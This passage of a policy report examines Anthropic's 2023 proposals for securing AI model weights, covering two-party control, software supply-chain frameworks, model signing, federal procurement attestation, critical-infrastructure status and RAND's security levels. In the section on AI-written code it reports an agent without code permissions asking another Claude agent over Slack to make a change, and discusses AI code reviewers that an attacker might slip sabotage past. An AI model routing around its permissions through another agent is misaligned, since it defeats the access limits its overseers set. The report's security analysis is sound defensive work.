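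They went further than Anthropic in one respect on access to weights, recommending only indirect access and suggesting that developers consider preventing all human access. But they list multi-party authorization, another name for the two-party control that Anthropic had called "necessary", among the extra protections that a developer might choose according to risk.

They were more cautious about treating models as software. They wrote that the usual methods for tracking versions and reproducing results work well for source code, but that developers are limited in how fully they can track what goes into the final weights. They asked developers to apply secure practices as far as possible and to document what those practices don't cover. They also excluded the deployment and operation of AI systems, whereas Anthropic's "secure model development framework" was meant to cover deployment.

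President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but NIST kept the document as voluntary guidance. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision of the main framework released in December 2025, proposes new practices for continuous improvement and for reliable updates. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and in April NIST still listed version 1.1 as final. The SLSA project is also drafting a track for detecting tampering with the build environment.

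### What a chain of custody can prove

Anthropic claimed that SSDF and SLSA together give any deployed AI system a chain of custody, so that people can trace a deployed model back to the company that developed it. This claim is largely right for unaltered copies. If the signature matches, nobody has changed the files since the key holder signed them. This is useful to people who download models, because a name alone proves little about who produced a model. Maruseac said that Hugging Face hosts several supposed producers of Meta's Llama models, and that some are security researchers demonstrating this problem.

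Tools for signing models became available after the post. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that can sign models of any size and format. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format that lets other programmers write compatible tools. Since March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, to sign models as users upload them. But in July 2026 Maruseac still described automatic signature checks by PyTorch and other software that loads models as a future possibility, and until such checks exist, some users will run models with unchecked signatures.

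The chain can also break when someone converts a model. Liu and Tsai point out that third parties usually quantize open models, and can sign a backdoored version as validly as a faithful one. The signature shows who published the converted file, but not whether the conversion was faithful. Maruseac's group wants to add a signed statement that one model is a quantized version of another. Each statement currently needs its own file, so a model with a long history could come with dozens of them. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a broader framework for tracking a model's provenance throughout its life. Users would still have to trust whoever signed a statement, unless an outsider could repeat the conversion.

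None of this prevents theft. A thief can copy the weights without the signature file, and the model will run exactly as before. If the developer obtains an unaltered stolen copy, it can recognise the file by its hash even without the signature. But the thief can defeat this comparison by slightly changing a single weight, which would have no noticeable effect on the model. A thief who runs the model privately gives the developer no file to examine. Anthropic's chain of custody therefore only helps people who want to show where their copy came from.

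Customers of a closed model such as Claude can't check the chain either, because they receive its replies but never its files. They have to trust the developer's own checks. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif writes that no system in production signs individual outputs to tie them to a particular model version. For a company like Anthropic, the main benefit of signing is that it can stop an insider from quietly replacing the approved weights. That is a good reason to sign models, but it addresses sabotage rather than the theft that Anthropic emphasised.

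### When AI writes most of the code

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says Claude now writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase. The process he describes is very different from one engineer reading another's work. He writes that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that the team could move only as fast as people could review the code.

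Anthropic now sorts its code by risk. Some codebases still require strict human approval. In the others, several AI agents review each proposed change alongside conventional scanning tools, and each agent looks for a narrow type of problem. Anthropic logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. New AI reviewers start on probation, during which people approve their comments and try to get malicious changes past them. Agents also write code on remote machines that can contact only approved internet addresses, so a hijacked agent has few places to send stolen data.

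Clinton says that engineers own the "final approval", but this is hard to reconcile with people reviewing only a sample of automated approvals. He gives no sampling rate. If people checked 5% of these approvals at random, a single malicious change that fooled the AI reviewers would have a 95% chance of avoiding human review. Weighting the sample by risk would lower that chance only if the change looked risky.

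As evidence that the system works, Clinton reports that the share of proposed changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. He also says the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Both figures come from the company. They suggest that AI reviewers find many ordinary mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence that the reviewers would catch deliberate sabotage, because an attacker can study the reviewers and design a change to get past them.

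Clinton argues that specialised agents don't share blind spots, so one can catch what another misses. Separate instructions probably help, but reviewers that all run on Claude could still share a weakness. Clinton does not say whether Anthropic also uses another company's model as a check.

He also describes a failure that followed a model upgrade. An agent that investigates outages contacted another Claude agent on Slack without being told to. The first agent had no permission to change code, so it asked the second to make the fix. This resembled the request to a coworker that Anthropic proposed in 2023, except that both parties were AI agents. A human reviewer caught the change. Clinton concluded that limits on an agent must also cover which other agents it can reach, and Anthropic now monitors its agents as a new type of insider threat.

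The usual records of how a developer made its software don't capture much of this. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that standard inventories of software components don't show which AI session made a change or whether a person reviewed it. The 2024 guidance for AI by Booth and colleagues deliberately makes no distinction between human and AI code, because they expect developers to check all of it for vulnerabilities. That is sensible for finding bugs, but a two-party rule also requires knowing whether a second person was involved. Anthropic's internal logs may show this. Clinton mentions neither SSDF nor SLSA, and does not say whether the code that handles model weights is among the codebases that still need human approval.

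## Procurement rules and a critical-infrastructure partnership with government

Anthropic could adopt two-party control and secure development practices itself, but it could not make other developers do the same. It proposed that the US government encourage them through conditions in federal contracts and a partnership like those in critical infrastructure, industries such as banking and electricity whose failure would badly damage the country. A purchasing rule puts pressure on any company that wants the contract, while critical-infrastructure status mainly gives companies and officials a way to share information.

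### The model Anthropic cited

Anthropic's example was Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2021), which President Biden signed in May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds breach. The order directed NIST to publish guidance on secure software development. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, would then require agencies to follow that guidance when they bought software. Next, the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal contracts, would consider a standard clause requiring suppliers to comply. Once that clause was final, agencies were to remove noncompliant products from their main purchasing contracts. None of this needed a new law, because the government was acting as a customer.

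In September 2022, OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* required agencies to obtain a self-attestation, a signed statement that the producer follows specified practices from SSDF, before using a covered product. Agencies could ask for an outside assessment if a product was critical enough. A producer that couldn't attest to a practice could identify it, explain how it was limiting the risk, and submit a plan to fix the gap. If the agency was satisfied, it could still use the software. Neither the agency nor the producer could publish these documents.

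Anthropic wrote in the post that the order had "motivated action" and that the software industry had "invested heavily" to keep its federal contracts. This is hard to confirm because no supplier had yet faced a deadline when the post appeared in July 2023. Agencies were supposed to collect the first attestations, for critical software, by 11 June, but on 9 June OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023) moved the deadline to three months after the approval of a standard form, which did not exist yet. Companies may well have spent money to prepare, but Anthropic gave no figures, and no supplier could yet have lost a contract under the scheme.

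The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, released its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) on 11 March 2024. Attestations for critical software were due on 8 June 2024 and for all other software on 8 September. In *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024), the Commerce Department told its buyers not to expect the contract clause before the June deadline, so they had to collect the forms under interim instructions.

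### Whether rules for cloud providers would reach everyone

Many AI developers rent computers from large cloud companies, and those companies sell to the government. Anthropic argued that procurement rules would therefore "have an effect similar to broad market regulation" and could work before any regulation was ready.

Federal procurement rules can improve security for private customers to some extent. A cloud provider that must secure the systems on which it builds its software to keep its federal customers is unlikely to run a second, weaker process for private ones, so an AI developer that rents the same service benefits without signing anything. OMB encouraged this by preferring attestations that covered a whole company or product line. The scheme also clearly covered cloud services. According to a notice reposted by the Cloud Security Alliance, FedRAMP, the programme that authorises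 cloud services for federal use, told providers to upload a signed form or an outside assessment.

But the cloud provider doesn't decide which of the developer's employees can copy the weights. An engineer with persistent access to her company's storage account can download them even if the data centre is perfectly secure. A rule for cloud providers improves the data centre's security but doesn't change the developer's own access rules, which two-party control is meant to tighten.

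OMB's June 2023 update narrowed the scheme further. Agencies needed attestations only from the maker of a finished product, not from the makers of its components. If a software company sold an agency an office assistant with another firm's model built in, presumably only the software company would have had to attest. OMB also exempted proprietary products that are free to the public, which seems to cover the free version of a chatbot. A developer with no federal business did not have to attest.

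The government can close some of these gaps by making contractors pass their duties down to subcontractors. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a proposed rule of this kind for sensitive but unclassified government information. Contractors would have to meet a NIST security standard, report incidents within 72 hours and impose the same safeguarding and reporting duties on subcontractors that receive the information. However, the rule covers the government's information, and a developer's weights are its own property, so a rule like this would protect the weights only if they were stored on the same systems.

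Anthropic's claim therefore holds for the data centres and cloud software that AI development runs on. To control access inside the developer, the government would need a rule that applied to the developer directly. Anthropic also proposed requirements for AI companies that contract with government, but like an ordinary purchasing condition, these would bind only the companies that sign those contracts, not the whole market.

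### How the attestation scheme ended

In January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed a second order, which was meant to have the government verify suppliers' attestations. The White House's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) acknowledged that some suppliers commit to security practices yet leave well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. Suppliers would send CISA evidence with their attestations, CISA would check a sample, and the National Cyber Director would publish the results with the suppliers' names. The order encouraged the director to refer attestations that failed the check to the Attorney General.

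The order also included a warning that secure development practices "are not sufficient" against well-resourced and determined nation-state attackers, who were Anthropic's greatest concern. Two-party control and the other measures in the post would have added protection, but the attestation form covered only software development.

President Trump cancelled the planned checks on 6 June 2025. The White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) removed the passages on evidence, sampling and the contract clause, but kept the SSDF update and a consortium with industry to show how to apply the framework. The National Law Review described the change as a shift towards guidance and agency discretion. The basic duty to collect attestations survived because it rested on OMB's 2022 memo.

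OMB withdrew that memo on 23 January 2026. Russell Vought, OMB's director, called the scheme "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now sets its own policy, and agencies may still use the form and ask suppliers for a list of the components in their software. The requirement for critical software was in force for about nineteen months. The standard contract clause never took effect in that time. An agenda published by the Federal Register (2025) in September 2025 still listed it at the proposed-rule stage, more than four years after Biden's first order.

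Lipner wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, an industry body for software security, had not found attestation especially burdensome, although OMB had called it a burden. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only a subset of SSDF. Lipner argued that an organisation with a mature security programme will almost certainly meet the requirements anyway and produce the evidence as it goes. That is plausible for large software companies, but it also suggests that the form changed little at the companies that found it easy. A small supplier would have had more work to do and more reason to complain. OMB's other criticism, that the process was "unproven", is harder to answer because the sampling that might have shown whether the attestations were true never began.

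This history is awkward for Anthropic's argument. The scheme it cited as a success in 2023 had barely started, relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, and lasted less than two years. A new administration can remove such a scheme without Congress, just as the previous one could create it.

Congress has since come closer to what Anthropic asked for, though only for defence. Section 1513 of the annual defence policy act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the department must then write the framework into its contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for certifying contractors' security. The framework would cover companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI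 for the department, so it could apply to both AI developers and their cloud providers. The department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### What critical-infrastructure status involves

A 2013 presidential directive listed sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors in the United States, and the memorandum that replaced it in April 2024 kept them. Each sector has a lead federal agency. The Treasury leads for financial services, and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, leads for information technology. Companies in a sector usually form a coordinating council that represents them, and a matching council brings the relevant agencies together. Most sectors also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which companies run and largely pay for.

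An ISAC is useful because attackers reuse their methods. For example, if an AI developer finds that someone posing as a recruiter sent one of its engineers a malicious file, it can send the file's hash and the attacker's internet addresses to the centre. The centre removes the developer's name and passes the details on, so a competitor can search its own laptops for the same file that afternoon. Government can add information that no company could find alone, such as an intelligence agency's warning that a foreign service has taken an interest in a particular laboratory. This is the best argument for Anthropic's request, because a developer can set up two-party control by itself but can't collect foreign intelligence.

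Companies may hold back information about attacks because they fear embarrassment, lawsuits or the appearance of colluding with competitors. A 2015 law gives them some protection from liability and antitrust claims when they share technical signs of an attack. Congress let that law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025, then renewed it for a short period.

Creating an AI sub-sector within information technology would have been a smaller change than it sounds. The IT sector already includes companies that produce software and online services, so AI developers could arguably take part in its council and its ISAC without any new designation. They would have gained their own council, officials assigned to their problems, and discussions focused on weight theft rather than all of IT security.

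Election systems offer a precedent for an AI sub-sector. In January 2017 the Secretary of Homeland Security designated them a sub-sector of government facilities without a vote in Congress. He told the states, several of which objected, that the designation brought no federal regulation and that using the department's help was voluntary. An ISAC for election offices followed in 2018, but CISA stopped funding it in early 2025. An AI sub-sector could presumably have been created just as quickly, and would also have depended on continuing official interest.

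Designation also creates no general duty to meet a security standard. Banks must protect their systems under banking laws, which examiners enforce, and this duty doesn't depend on their being designated critical infrastructure. Incident reporting is a partial exception, since a 2022 law requires CISA to write reporting rules for organisations in these sectors. Anthropic's comparison with financial services therefore covers only half of how that sector works. The company asked for the cooperation banks have with government and left compulsory requirements to its separate suggestion about procurement and later regulation. Starting with cooperation makes some sense in a young industry without agreed standards, but a developer with poor security could have joined the sub-sector and attended every briefing without improving its security.

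### What government and industry did instead

The government did not create the sub-sector when it revised the system in April 2024. Several other measures served some of the same purposes, but no public record links any of them to Anthropic's post.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came closest to official oversight of weight security. Besides giving NIST its task on secure development, it used the Defense Production Act to require companies developing the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department who owned the weights and what physical and cyber measures protected them. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, more than any model known at the time had used. The order set no minimum security standard, so a company with weak protection could comply by reporting it accurately. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports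 in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, access to their major new models before and after release, for testing and joint research. This is close public-private cooperation, but it concerns what the models can do and gives the institute no role in inspecting how the companies guard the weights. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

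Industry took up information sharing on its own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, on 26 July 2023, the day after the post. In March 2025 the Forum reported that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers much of what Anthropic wanted from sharing "between and among industry labs", but it excludes non-members and, as a private agreement, can't supply government intelligence.

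The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Its stated purpose was to share warnings about AI security across the critical-infrastructure sectors, so it was aimed at least as much at power companies and hospitals that use AI as at AI developers. Another item, closer to Anthropic's request, called for defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading AI developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insider threats. Both items were recommendations to agencies, and the plan itself established neither.

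Congress added a narrower measure in the defence act of December 2025. According to Lawfare's summary, Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-states. The guidance addresses Anthropic's main concern and draws on the agency that knows most about such attackers, but developers can ignore it.

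States have imposed the firmest duties. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. Developers choose the measures, so they could comply without two-party control. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovers a foreign intelligence service has secretly copied its weights may not have to report it as a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

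### Anthropic's requests in June 2026

Three years after the post, Anthropic (2026) published *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, a set of legislative proposals written mainly for the federal government. The framework has about a page on security. It no longer proposes either of the 2023 instruments, and it does not mention two-party control, SSDF or SLSA.

| Subject | July 2023 post | June 2026 framework |
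|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Frontier developers, with government contractors first | Those that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
| Security measures | Two-party control, SSDF and SLSA | A security programme that holds up against outsiders and insiders, in proportion to the harm a theft could do |
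| Legal force | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Compulsory |
| Outside scrutiny | None described | Detailed documents for a government agency on request, and reports on the types of weakness that testing finds |
| Theft of weights | No reporting duty | Report to the agency within 15 days |
| Sharing information | A sub-sector of the IT sector | Reporting channels and legal protection for companies that share |

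The new proposals are stronger in several ways. They would bind large developers that never sell to the government. They count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a reportable incident, which would close California's gap. Developers would also have to hire people to attack their defences regularly, including from the position of an insider, and tell the agency what kinds of problems they found and how much progress they had made in fixing them. Anthropic's 2023 proposals gave officials no way to check whether two-party control worked.

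They are also vaguer about what a developer must do. An official could check whether a company has abolished persistent access, but would find it much harder to judge whether a programme is "scaled to the consequences of compromise". The looser wording is defensible, since a law that prescribed coworker approval in 2023 would fit AI agents badly today, and Anthropic wants an agency that could keep guidance up to date. However, Anthropic lists no penalty for poor security as such, only for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and for making false statements about compliance. A developer that honestly described a weak programme might therefore face few consequences until somebody stole its model.

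Anthropic still asks for cooperation, but in a different form. It wants legal safe harbours so that developers can share threat intelligence and defensive research with each other and with government. It also wants channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That it is still asking suggests the arrangements made since 2023 have not settled the matter. The framework still uses the term "critical infrastructure", but for water utilities, hospitals and other possible targets of AI-assisted attacks, and Anthropic no longer proposes the label for AI developers.

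### Purchasing power in a different dispute

Early in 2026 the Defense Department used its purchasing power against Anthropic in a way the company had not foreseen in its post. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work, including by contractors.

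The government has defended the designation on security grounds. It cited the opaque and fast-changing way developers build and refine AI models, and a breakdown of trust with Anthropic, according to MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*. Anthropic says the designation is unlawful retaliation for its position on how the military may use its models, and challenged it in court in March 2026. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures that month, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a parallel designation.

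The concern about opacity has some merit, because the department has to take the developer's word for what it is using. But that is true of every closed model, so opacity alone doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic. The argument depends mostly on the breakdown of trust, which grew out of a dispute over terms of use.

In 2023 Anthropic counted on procurement because government business matters to cloud providers and other large companies far beyond the contracts themselves. The designation used the same leverage, putting pressure on contractors that used Claude as well as on Anthropic. A government that can make better security a condition of its contracts can also set other conditions, and Anthropic's post did not propose any limits on them.

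## How the proposals were received, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic's post drew little direct response. The traceable public reactions are a short trade-press article, a few forum comments and a policy proposal by students, nearly all friendly. The ideas faced more scrutiny that autumn, when the UK government asked AI companies for their safety policies and a wider argument began over how closely anyone should guard model weights.

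### The first readers

McKay summarised the post for the trade site Maginative in *Anthropic Calls for Stringent Security Safeguards for Frontier AI Models* and quoted no outside expert. He wrote that Anthropic was "leading by example", crediting the company for work it had described only as in progress. He also wrote that the controls together could prevent unauthorised access, although Anthropic had warned that two-party control depends on many other practices.

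One commenter on a discussion forum that carried the text of Anthropic's post was happy that the company was taking security seriously but "a little sad" about how little it said on cooperation with government. The complaint was fair, because Anthropic gave the subject three sentences, in which it named no agency and did not say what information companies and officials should share.

Another comment listed measures people had proposed elsewhere, such as background checks on key staff, hired attackers to test the defences, a policy on disclosing breaches, and protection against people who copy a model by collecting its answers. Anthropic had mentioned none of these by name. RAND recommended some version of each the following year.

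The student proposal, which won a fellowship's policy competition, went furthest in adopting Anthropic's ideas. The three students wanted a common security standard for all frontier developers, with two-party control as a first step. They took their example of two-party control from nuclear security, so they may have had a stricter rule in mind than approval by a coworker. They hoped that three companies would adopt advanced practices by the end of 2025 and all frontier developers by 2027, with government regulation by 2030. They also argued that voluntary adoption could not last because companies that spend less on security gain an advantage over their competitors, an argument Anthropic had left out. They wanted AI to become critical infrastructure within the IT sector, but admitted that they had not looked closely at what this would involve.

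### The UK request for safety policies

Before hosting an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK asked leading AI companies to set out their policies in nine areas, including the security of model weights. The companies published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* is about 90 words long. In it, the company called itself "a consistent advocate" for stronger security at frontier labs, repeated the opening sentence of the July post, and referred readers to that post for its views and practices. Three months after the July post, Anthropic still did not say which of its systems two-party control covered.

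Within days, 15 outside researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared the answers with 42 practices that the government had published on the same day as the answers. They gave an answer two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet and none for the rest. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

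Anthropic's 82% score is weak evidence about its security. The score covers all nine areas, and the company did especially well on responsible scaling because it was the only one that had already published such a policy. The reviewers' written summary gives no separate security result for Anthropic. The reviewers also scored only what the companies had written and did not inspect their systems. They called Microsoft's security controls excellent but thought the company could show more commitment to protecting weights through mechanisms such as multi-party authorization. So at least one group of outside experts already treated multi-party authorization, Anthropic's main proposal, as something a large company should have.

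The reviewers called the 42 items "best practices", a stronger description than the government's own. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* said that some companies already followed some of the processes, while academics and civil society were still discussing others. It was offered as a guide for readers of the companies' policies and left each company to judge which practices applied to it.

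The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, gave a less favorable assessment in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). Nate Soares of MIRI ranked Anthropic's policies first overall but considered no company's policies adequate. Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely, described Anthropic as "aspirational about security". He wrote that Anthropic could point only to its advocacy, whereas older technology companies had decades of experience. He doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had security as impressive as Amazon's, though he did not know how well Amazon protected its AI teams.

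Gray slightly understated Anthropic's case, since the company had also said it was implementing the controls. But outsiders couldn't check this, and he saw the same problem with the whole exercise. If one company offered a maximum reward of $15,000 for reporting a security flaw and another offered $20,000, a reader would learn almost nothing about which was safer. Soares wanted independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was creating, so that nobody had to take the company's word for it.

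### The objection from advocates of open models

In December 2023 VentureBeat interviewed Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer. He said he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect one file, which held Claude's weights, the terabyte or so of numbers that make up the model. He worried less about losing valuable intellectual property than about proliferation, the spread of a powerful technology to people who would misuse it. Clinton and the critics in the article disagreed about whether weights deserved the priority Anthropic gave them, and two-party control did not come up.

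Their case starts from what people can do with published weights. A researcher who has them can look for hidden flaws, study how the model works inside, and adapt it to a language its developer ignored. Customers of a closed model can only send it questions and read the replies. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by VentureBeat, argued that open models also counter market concentration and speed up innovation. The brief held that the risk of open weights should be measured against what closed models and older technologies already allow, and it called the evidence for any added risk "quite limited".

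Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommended the brief for policymakers who "discuss AI weights like munitions rather than a medium". Until 1996, US export rules listed strong encryption software as a munition, and a programmer who put it online risked a criminal investigation. If officials came to see weights the same way, they could treat a university that publishes a model as an arms exporter. Closed developers would lose little from such a rule and might gain, because free models compete with theirs.

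Anthropic's statements gave this fear some support. The company had wanted protection for the research behind the models as well as the weights, and in his Senate testimony Amodei treated theft and "uncontrolled release" as two ways a trained system could be exported.

The reply is that two-party control governs staff at a company that has decided to keep its weights private, and doesn't restrict a company that wants to publish. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and also promised the White House that it would protect its unreleased frontier weights.

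Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, said that security usually comes from openness and that relying on secrecy is bad practice. This is good advice about the design of a security system, which experts can improve if they can see it, and Anthropic did publish the outline of its design. But a company can publish that design without releasing the model it protects. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, said it was "too late" to worry about leaks because capable models were already free to download. He was right about those models, and Clinton agreed that current open models didn't pose the risks that most concerned Anthropic. But a stronger model that is still on a company's servers may be worth protecting.

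Heather Frase, of Georgetown University, pointed out that a flaw in ordinary open-source software, such as a free operating system, mostly hurts the people who install it, while misuse of a model is likely to hurt other people, such as the targets of a scam that uses a faked voice or face.

However, the reply separates theft from publication only by who decides. If a model is too dangerous for even one thief to have, letting everybody download it is presumably worse. MIRI drew that conclusion openly. Soares welcomed the UK's request for security controls and wanted the government to add that the world can't indefinitely survive the open release of weights. Bankston's fear was therefore reasonable, at least about where some supporters of strong security hoped the policy would lead. The two sides disagree about how dangerous a particular model is, and approval rules can't settle that.

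In July 2026, Anthropic was still answering the accusation that it wanted to ban open-weight models. More than 50 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, had backed a letter against broad limits on such models, and Anthropic had not signed it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026), Amodei replied that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He said that open models without dangerous capabilities benefit the public, but that open weights can carry more risk than closed ones because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale copying of models through their answers, and compulsory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

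His denial is consistent with the 2023 post, in which Anthropic did not propose any limit on publishing. But the same test would affect open and closed developers differently. If a model failed, a closed developer could add monitoring or restrict who uses it, while an open developer, who has fewer ways to reduce the risk after release, might have to keep the weights private. Compulsory testing could therefore stop the release of particular open models, even though it is not a ban.

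### RAND's report on model weights

RAND's newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (30 May 2024) announced its full report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. An interim version had appeared in 2023. In the report's main chapters and detailed lists of measures, RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but not the July 2023 post, so there is no good reason to call the report a reaction to the post.

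RAND and Anthropic are not fully independent sources. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion), 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It also thanks Clinton for his contribution. Anthropic used a draft of RAND's work in its scaling policy. Where the two agree, they may be partly repeating the same people's views.

RAND first sorted attackers into five groups by skill, money and staff. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights and looked for real cases of each. With the experts' help, it scored how likely each group was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%).

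RAND based its recommendations on these scores, generally assigning a defence to the lowest level at which attackers score above 1. For bribery, the two weakest groups score 1. The third, which includes organised criminals, scores 4, meaning a 60% to 80% chance that a bribe brings the attacker closer to the weights, so defences against bribery start at level 3. RAND then adjusted the lists of defences in further rounds with the experts.

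| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of their operation | Measures closest to Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Limited access to weights, with a log |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SSDF |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but better access | No persistent access; approval by at least two people for sensitive code |
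| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SLSA level 3; a delay before code changes take effect |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Nobody works with the system alone |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND did not say which level a given model needs, and it presented the lists as a starting point for security teams, not a standard.

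The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and argued over the details of the third. They disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state's most important operations. RAND's case for two-party control is therefore stronger than its case for more elaborate measures against states.

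### Where RAND and Anthropic differ

RAND's lists include all three practices that Anthropic named, but RAND would introduce them in a different order. Anthropic put two-party control first, while RAND places SSDF one level before two-party control and generally advises organisations to get one level working well before investing in the next. On that advice, a new lab should first keep its software up to date, gather its weights on a few monitored servers and adopt SSDF.

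RAND was also less enthusiastic than Anthropic about SLSA. It asked for level 3 but called the scheme "far from a guarantee" and noted that SLSA did not cover a program's outside components.

Anthropic and RAND differed most on how to defend against state attackers. Anthropic presented two-party control as a defence against even the most advanced attackers. In RAND's scheme, coworker approval is part of a level meant to stop criminals and insiders, and a company facing a capable intelligence agency needs much more. Anthropic had accepted part of this when it wrote that it would have to move beyond its own recommendations as models improved.

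Some of RAND's additions address specific weaknesses in coworker approval, such as the risk that an attacker controls both employees' laptops. At level 4, a change to the code that guards the weights must wait, for example 24 hours, so other employees have time to notice and block it. At level 5, even authorised staff can't touch the system without another trusted person present, which is much closer to the nuclear rule than to Anthropic's.

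RAND also wanted limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Such limits still work if a careless or corrupt coworker approves a thief's access, because the approval doesn't change how much data the thief can take. One of RAND's examples for level 3 allows each researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month and caps the number of such accounts at 50. Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte and quantization can shrink it to a quarter of that size. One dishonest researcher who used the whole allowance for theft would need 250 months, or almost 21 years, to take the 250 gigabytes, and all 50 together would need five months.

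The experts argued heatedly about limiting outbound data. Some said the limit would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others said it would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first group when the model is large and the limit covers every route by which data can leave. RAND warned that the method might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous, since a thief could steal one without exceeding the limit.

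They also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. For level 3, RAND suggested limiting flexible but output-limited access to 100 people and direct access on an isolated network to 50. Anthropic's proposal had set no limit, so a thousand employees could be eligible as long as each had to request access.

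RAND covered less than Anthropic in other respects. It dealt only with the theft of weights, not with sabotage or the chain of custody. It also left out government action, so it did not assess procurement rules or an AI sub-sector.

One of RAND's findings counts against the comparison with critical infrastructure. RAND cited a US intelligence assessment that several foreign services can break into various kinds of American infrastructure, and concluded that the requirements and resources those sectors receive don't reliably protect them against other states. An AI developer with the same status as a bank could remain just as exposed. RAND also judged that no organisation could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. This is a better reason for cooperating with government than any Anthropic gave in its three sentences on the subject.

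## What the Responsible Scaling Policy took up, 2023 to 2025

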